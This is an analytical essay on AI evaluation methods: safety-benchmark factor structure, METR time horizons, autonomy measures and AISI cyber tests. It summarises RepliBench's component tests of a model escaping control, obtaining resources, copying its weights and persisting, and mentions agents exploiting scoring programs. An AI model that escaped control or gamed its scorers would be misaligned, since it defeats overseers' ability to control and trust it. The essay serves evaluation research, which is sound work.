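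#### How many kinds of safety?

Ai2's single safety dimension doesn't show that safety is one thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and no reasoning benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors across 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

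The first factor has benchmarks at opposite ends. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of every kind would score higher on the first two and lower on the third. An unweighted average of the suite would favour such a model, since more of the tests reward refusing than answering.

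The two studies are compatible, because the number of factors researchers find depends on which tests they include. Differences among safety tests are easier to see when researchers analyze those tests alone, because the larger differences between reasoning and safety tests can obscure them. An evaluator who wants to know whether "safety" or "cyber capability" has several parts should therefore include several tests of each suspected part.

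Even several factors may not explain which questions a model gets right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a map on which each model and each question has a position. Of two models with the same overall ability, the one closer to a question is more likely to answer it correctly.

### Accounting for model size

Ren and colleagues' capability score was closely related to training compute, and factors from other studies similarly follow model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this link to scale is a defect in both main ways of estimating capabilities from benchmark scores.

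Latent factor models come from psychology, where researchers used them to develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of cognitive abilities. They allow for errors specific to each test. But they have no term for a language model's size, because nothing about a person predicts test scores the way parameter count does for a language model. As a result, the largest factor tends to be a proxy for size.

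Scaling laws come from computer science and predict a model's performance from its size or training compute. A recent kind of scaling law first reduces a table of benchmark scores to a few principal components, the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variance, and then treats these components as the models' capabilities. This method doesn't account for measurement error. If models lose points on one test because of its odd answer format, the loss becomes part of their estimated capabilities.

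Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with error at both steps:

$$f_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}, \qquad y_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik} f_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, $f_{jk}$ is its level of capability $k$, and $u_{jk}$ is the part of that level that size doesn't explain. $y_{ij}$ is the model's score on test $i$, after a transformation that corrects for guessing and makes the logistic curve linear. $L_{ik}$ is how strongly scores on the test depend on the capability, and $e_{ij}$ is error.

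Kearns fitted the structured model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The data covered 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning steps and intuitions about meaning, and the third as reasoning over many steps, which appears mostly in the largest language models.

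The results don't quite support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. A version with the transformed scores but no term for size also split into three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the logistic transformation probably broke up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that reward fit and penalise complexity, which is some evidence that size belongs in the model.

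The structured model also predicted new tasks slightly better. Kearns left out each task in turn, fitted the models to the lower 80% of scores on it and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal-component approach and 3.56 for size alone. However, the structured model beat the principal-component approach on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task. The result is promising but weak evidence that the structured model generalises better.

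In another analysis of the same leaderboard, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found support for a general factor. They compared six possible structures for all six benchmarks, including a separate factor for each benchmark and a single factor for everything. They preferred a general factor plus a specific one for each benchmark, which best predicted answers they had held back. A more flexible structure, which also let the specific factors correlate, fitted the original data slightly better but predicted the held-back answers much worse, so a good fit is not enough to choose a structure.

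Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor's relation to size was very stable. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because Kearns looked for differences within one benchmark and Hardy and colleagues looked across six.

### Limits of these audits

#### Related models

As Hardy and colleagues point out, the shared origins of many leaderboard models make the results look more precise than they are and tilt them towards the largest families. A standard formula from survey sampling gives an idea of how much this can matter. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and models in a family correlate at $\rho$, an average over them is only as precise as one over

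$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent models. With invented figures of 4,000 models, families of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 79.

Dropping the near-copies leaves a small sample of models, which causes other problems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark data under 18,000 conditions, so they knew the true values. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

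Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this in real data. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions in the AdvBench benchmark that most sharply separated the models in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated slope. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised that figure to 68%.

#### Abilities that rise together

Training compute makes unrelated skills correlate, and an audit can't avoid this problem. If skill at chemistry and skill at writing exploits each correlated at 0.9 with compute and had nothing else in common, the audit would find one factor, even though the two skills would be uncorrelated among models trained with the same amount of compute.

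Most audits include models of very different sizes, while decisions about safety usually concern the few strongest models, which may differ much less in compute. One factor could therefore explain most of the variance among all models and still be a poor guide to how the best models differ. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of parameter count, so size explains some of the correlation but far from all of it. The rest could come from a shared ability or from other things that improve many skills at once, such as better training data.

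#### Factors without names

An analysis produces numbers for each factor, but a person has to decide what the factor represents, and the numbers themselves are partly a matter of convention. In the model with two abilities, the predictions depend only on the sum $a_1 C_1 + a_2 C_2$, which doesn't change if a researcher rotates the abilities and the weights by the same angle. An analysis that yields "safety" and "reasoning" could equally well yield one factor that increases with both and another that increases with safety but decreases with reasoning. Researchers usually choose the rotation in which each test depends mainly on one factor, because it is easiest to interpret. The direction of each factor is also arbitrary. For example, in one of Ai2's plots, a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model.

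Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks go together, and that they can't clearly decide between two and three factors. Their three groups of benchmarks also differ in how they score answers, which is another reason for doubt. All four refusal strictness benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Both contextual harm benchmarks search the answer for fixed phrases. The two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scorers, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is meant to test refusal of harmful requests.

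The first factor probably reflects refusal, since a general tendency to refuse explains why OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with the others. The "contextual harm" factor is more questionable because it includes AdvBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests just as HarmBench does. This is the confusion of trait and method that Campbell and Fiske's matrix can reveal. Researchers could investigate it fairly easily by rescoring the existing AdvBench answers with a language model as the judge. If AdvBench then moved to the same factor as HarmBench, the third factor would mostly have been an effect of phrase matching.

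## Autonomy: tests that rest on different concepts

Statistical audits compare what models can do, so they need tests that score each model on some ability. Several well-known measures of AI autonomy don't do this. One records how long people let an agent run before it stops. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages.) Another scores the software around a model without running the model.

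Researchers use "autonomy" to mean at least four things. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish unaided. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests abilities that a model would need in order to acquire resources and keep itself running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom users give an agent. Other researchers treat autonomy as something developers choose when they design a product. One model could score high on some of these measures and low on others without any of them being wrong.

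### How METR calculates a time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a unit that most people understand, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model would complete with a 50% success rate.

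METR starts by timing people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded.

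Nguyen and Fithian analysed the 228-task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. An agent attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent got credit by exploiting the scoring program, and reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)}}$$

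where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which determines how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. This resembles the one-ability model that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index, except that the logarithm of human time takes the place of an abstract difficulty.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 and the expected success rate is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is +1.2 and the rate is about 23%.

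The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. METR (2026) publishes a formula for this, which in the notation above becomes

$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{\ln(1/p - 1)/b}$$

The example model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

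The slope and the assumption that the curve is logistic both matter to anyone who wants to use the model for real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The success rate then halves with each additional $h$ minutes, so it equals $2^{-t/h}$ for a task that would take a person $t$ minutes. The table compares the two curves for a horizon of 120 minutes.

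| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

Two models with identical horizons could therefore differ by a factor of almost four on a day's work.

Neither curve gives the chance of success on a particular task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did over six runs of each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Much of a task's difficulty for GPT-5 must therefore come from something other than its length. This also counts against a literal reading of the half-life, in which failures occur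 at random.

### METR's results

In early 2025, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours.

The suite then began to run out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the seven-month rate. Cotra explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were only estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

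METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the post's main figures, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold with a seven-month doubling time. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

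The models did much worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure is therefore good evidence about work that a program can check, but much weaker evidence about choosing what to work on.

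METR notes that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can run by itself for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. METR also notes that the horizon doesn't cover all intellectual work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

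The human times are also for people new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon isn't a day's work for an experienced employee. Real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole product, as METR's study of merged code also found.

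Finally, a large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. It is interested in tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only given the earlier attempts. METR helpfully states this working definition, which is narrower than "how much work a model can do".

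### When two time horizons disagree

Time horizons can depend on the tasks used to measure them, so they aren't always directly comparable even though they share a unit. METR (2026) reports that when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell.

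The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at about 196 days. For models since 2023 alone, it fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons would grow 4.6-fold in a year with a 165-day doubling time and 6.9-fold with a 131-day one, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Both suites are supposed to measure how long a software task a model can finish unaided, so different concepts can't explain this disagreement. Under the four readings of a difference, the first thing to look for is a fault. METR found one in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included an unintended penalty, so the curves weren't the best fit to the data. But METR had used the same procedure for both suites, so this fault probably doesn't explain most of the difference between them.

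The mix of tasks is a better candidate. In its January report, METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is sensitive to this mix. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite, so the horizons of the strongest models depended heavily on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in the human times matter. If all the times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies all the horizons by that factor, which doesn't change their growth rate.

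An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have had stronger people work on the harder tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight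 line did, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the horizons from the straight-line method. So METR's well-known chart may be a better record of how ability has grown than of how long a task each model can do. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and that nobody can tell from the existing tasks where it would be.

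Some differences come from changing the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without chain of thought, the written reasoning that models normally produce before they answer. Under this condition, the model's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks. This doesn't contradict a horizon of a working week, because the test uses the same unit but a different working definition. It measures how much a model can do without written reasoning, which matters to people who hope to catch dangerous plans by reading that reasoning.

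#### Horizons inside the companies

The gap between METR's figures and data from AI companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the 50% horizon around two or three hours, when METR's figure was about a working week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

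*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. For the same models at 80% success, Naam finds that METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the METR-style estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes.

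These ratios are weaker evidence against METR than they seem. Naam extrapolated the long horizons from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rather than using METR measurements. The internal tasks were also whatever researchers chose to delegate, and some may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 75% of the time and never reach 80%. METR's suite contains fewer impossible tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it.

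But Naam is right that the two kinds of figure can't be used interchangeably. Both seem to describe how long a research task an agent can finish without help, and someone planning a research project would want the figure from real work. OpenAI could find out what causes the gap by taking a sample of its internal tasks, writing instructions for them as complete as METR's, and having an expert confirm that each task is possible. If agents then succeeded much more often, unclear requests and impossible tasks would explain much of the difference. If they didn't, METR's tasks are probably easier for AI than real research tasks of the same length.

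### RepliBench: acquiring resources and staying in operation

Some people worry that an autonomous AI model could escape its developer's control and keep itself running. A long time horizon would probably help a model do this, but the model would also need abilities that debugging software for a week doesn't require. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), created at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests more of the necessary abilities.

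RepliBench divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting the copy up on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. It tests these areas separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families, instead of asking a model to replicate itself from start to finish. The paper tested five leading models of the time.

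The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they could do many parts of it and were improving quickly. The models had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up deployments that would last. All five are now far behind the best models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

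The success rates also reflect lenient scoring. The researchers gave a model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. This scoring is a sensible way to look for early signs of a dangerous ability, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model would succeed in a real attempt, where a single failure might alert somebody.

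RepliBench is an example of component measurement, but averaging its component scores could be very misleading. A model presumably needs all four areas to replicate and survive. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time in three of them and 5% of the time in the fourth. Its average is 69%, but its chance of succeeding in all four is less than 4% if the four outcomes are independent. The score in the weakest area is therefore more informative than the average. Even a model that passed every part separately might fail to carry them out in sequence, so the ability to complete long tasks also matters.

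Neither RepliBench nor METR's time horizon shows whether a model would try to escape control. They test what it can do when someone asks.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Anthropic studied autonomy in the use of its products, mainly Claude Code, a programming agent. It describes autonomy informally as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It states that autonomy in this sense also depends on the user's habits and the product's design, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

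Its main measure is the length of a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps Anthropic would have expected at each new release if the models' ability were the only cause.

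These longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither change should reduce a model's ability, so the decline illustrates how different this concept is from METR's.

Turn length is an imperfect measure even of how much freedom users give a model, because a faster model finishes the same work in shorter turns. Anthropic therefore looked at oversight directly, and two of its measures seem to conflict. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

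Experienced users give Claude more autonomy if it is measured by how rarely they require prior approval, but less if it is measured by how often they interrupt. Anthropic suggests that people stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so part of the drop in prior approval may come from people adjusting their settings. Either measure alone would have given an evaluator a misleading picture.

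Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks of whether a system was still working averaged 8.0 for autonomy, and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Neither requires much ability, and a simple program could have sent reminders decades ago. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk, while the reminders averaged 1.7 for risk.

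About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. This estimate is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's data also didn't show whether people reviewed the results later.

#### A long horizon with short turns

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These results don't conflict, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task in a test where nobody intervenes, while Anthropic's is the time Claude worked before someone or something stopped it. The gap is also smaller than it appears, since an agent five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour.

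Anthropic nevertheless concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people could intervene somewhat less without getting worse results. It doesn't show how much further they could cut back, and a 50% success rate would be a good reason to keep watching the model's work.

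A success rate measured with supervision can also make it hard to see how much the supervision contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A company that counted these tasks as successes would get a high completion rate, but METR's definition would exclude the human help.

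### Autonomy as a design decision

Developers decide in advance when an agent has to ask for permission, and several proposals define autonomy by these decisions. The idea is older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and carmakers use levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. The descriptions in the table also draw on *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which applies the levels to risk management in companies.

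| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the agent, which acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but not otherwise take part |

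By this definition, a weak model can be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to explore the game Minecraft, as an example of level 5. GPT-4's time horizon on METR's software tasks is about four minutes. A product that asks for approval before every command would be near the bottom of the scale, even if its model had a time horizon of a working week.

A high level also doesn't guarantee that the user's remaining role means much. At level 4, people may approve requests without reading them, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. The agent would still be level 4 by design, but in practice it would have nearly the freedom of level 5. Measuring how people use the agent, as Anthropic does, could reveal this, while examining only the design could not.

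Even proposals of this kind can use the same word differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, where the AI advises a person who asks for help, but level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the person advises the AI. A report that a product has reached the "consultant" level is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

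*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) describes a way to score such decisions without running the agent, by examining its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and determines when it has to stop. An earlier version of the paper, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the impact that the agent's actions can have and the oversight that people have over them. It demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications made with it.

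Suppose two companies use the same model to manage email. One company's code lets the agent draft messages but requires a person to press "send". The other's lets the agent send messages and delete old ones without asking. A reviewer could see this difference in the code within minutes and at no risk, whereas a test might need many runs before the agent deleted anything important. But the code wouldn't show whether the agent writes sensible emails, or whether the employee who presses "send" reads them first. A low autonomy score based on the code also gives limited reassurance if the model is capable enough to get around the restrictions.

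### One word or several?

All four concepts concern what an AI system does without human direction, and they affect one another. Users are more likely to leave an agent alone if it can finish long tasks, and a developer is more likely to build a product with few approval steps if users want one. The harm that an unsupervised agent could do plausibly depends on both its ability and its permissions. A regulator who considered only one of these could miss a capable model that is about to get more freedom, or a mediocre one that already controls something important.

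Hempel's reasoning would justify treating autonomy as a single concept with several parts if the parts together predicted something that none of them predicts well alone. Serious accidents involving agents would be an obvious candidate. Researchers could record the time horizon, permissions and actual supervision of many deployed agents and check which combinations precede accidents. Until someone does this, the usefulness of a combined measure of autonomy remains a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence.

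The case for using separate words is stronger at present, because people already confuse the concepts. METR has to explain on its results page that a time horizon isn't how long an agent can act autonomously, which is what many readers would assume. Anthropic included METR's five-hour figure in its own study partly to explain why the study's numbers were so much lower.

The concepts also describe different things. A time horizon describes a model with a particular set of tools, a design level describes a product, and turn length describes how a group of people used a product during a given period. An update that turns on approval requests could lower a product's autonomy level without changing what the model can do. If a safety policy sets a limit on "autonomy", a company might claim that such an update satisfies it, even if the limit was meant to address the risk of someone stealing the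 model and running it without the product's restrictions.

Evaluators could keep "autonomy" as a general heading and use a more specific term for each result, such as "unaided task length", "self-replication ability", "freedom in use" or "permission level". This would take little effort, and it would show readers that a disagreement between two measures of unaided task length, such as the one between METR's figures and OpenAI's, needs further testing, while a difference between unaided task length and permission level usually doesn't.

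## Offensive cyber capability: separate skills and complete attacks

People who measure offensive cyber capability agree more about what they are measuring than people who measure autonomy do. Most of them want to know how much a model could help someone attack computer systems. They still need several tests, because an attack takes several skills, and a model that has all of them might still fail to combine them over the many steps of a complete attack.

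The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI both test models' offensive cyber capability with short tasks that need one or a few skills, and with complete attacks on simulated networks. AISI mostly reports the two kinds of result side by side. OpenAI has to use its results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because its safety policy requires them above a certain level of cyber capability.

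### AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's narrow tasks cover areas such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites, and cryptography. AISI sorts them by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used these tasks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include results from older models.

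| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at every task, and AISI averaged the success rates. In each attempt, a model could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes.

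In the cyber ranges, experts place the vulnerabilities so that an attacker must complete a series of steps in order. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps the model completed.

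The narrow tasks measure specific skills, while the ranges measure whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself, so the two kinds of test have different working definitions of offensive cyber capability. Even the ranges don't cover everything an attacker does, because they start once the attacker has access to the network.

### Four months behind or seven

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Open models' lag behind closed ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured this lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the strongest open-weight models at the time, by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that performed about as well.

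| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the newer range, but V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside it, because V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that AISI doesn't count among the best closed models for cyber.

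Months are easy to understand but are a coarse unit. GLM-5.2 is four months behind if it is matched to Opus 4.6 and seven if it is matched to Opus 4.5, an earlier version of the same Anthropic model. A fairly small change in score could have moved it from one to the other. A gap in months also doesn't show how much ability separates the models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that the July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

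### Why the ranges show a larger gap

AISI regards the ranges as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them but many narrow tasks. Ten runs show fairly well how a model does on The Last Ones, but they all use the same network and the same 32 steps, so a model that lacks one skill could get stuck in the same place every time. The results on AISI's other ranges were broadly consistent, which makes it less likely that The Last Ones is an unusual test.

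There is little sign that a fault in the testing explains the difference. V4-Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The underestimate might be larger on the ranges, where a model relies for longer on the software that gives it tools and manages its memory, but AISI doesn't report testing this.

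Difficulty could explain much of GLM-5.2's result, because small differences add up when a model has to complete steps in order. Suppose a model completes each step with probability $p$ and stops at its first failure. In a range with 32 steps, the average number it completes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is 15.3 steps, and with $p = 0.90$ it is 8.7. The stronger model would complete the whole attack in 19% of runs and the weaker one in 3%. But 70 narrow tasks could easily fail to distinguish 95% from 90%, because a score of 90% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points if we treat the tasks as a random sample. Two models could therefore get similar scores on the narrow tasks and very different scores on the range, even if both tests depended on a single ability.

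This explanation works less well for V4-Pro, which was level with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but behind Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 is probably weaker than Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, so V4-Pro probably beats Sonnet 4.5 on them. Greater difficulty alone wouldn't reverse that order on The Last Ones. Unless chance or the setup is responsible, the ranges must depend more than the narrow tasks do on some ability that V4-Pro lacks.

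The obvious candidate is the ability to keep a long task on track, which METR's time horizon also depends on. But AISI cautions that how far a model gets through a cyber range doesn't show why it stalled. The model may lack the cyber skill for a particular step, or be unable to sustain planning and execution for that long.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. If it were generally bad at long attacks, we might expect it to fall behind gradually. The sudden stall looks more like it didn't know how to do one particular step. But this isn't conclusive, because a model also has more to keep track of at step 11 than at step 1.

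AISI could separate the two explanations by turning the step where a model stalls into a narrow task and giving the model everything it would have learned by that point. A model that succeeds has the skill and probably struggles with long tasks, while one that fails lacks the skill. AISI could also start some runs just after the difficult step to see whether the model can finish the rest of the attack.

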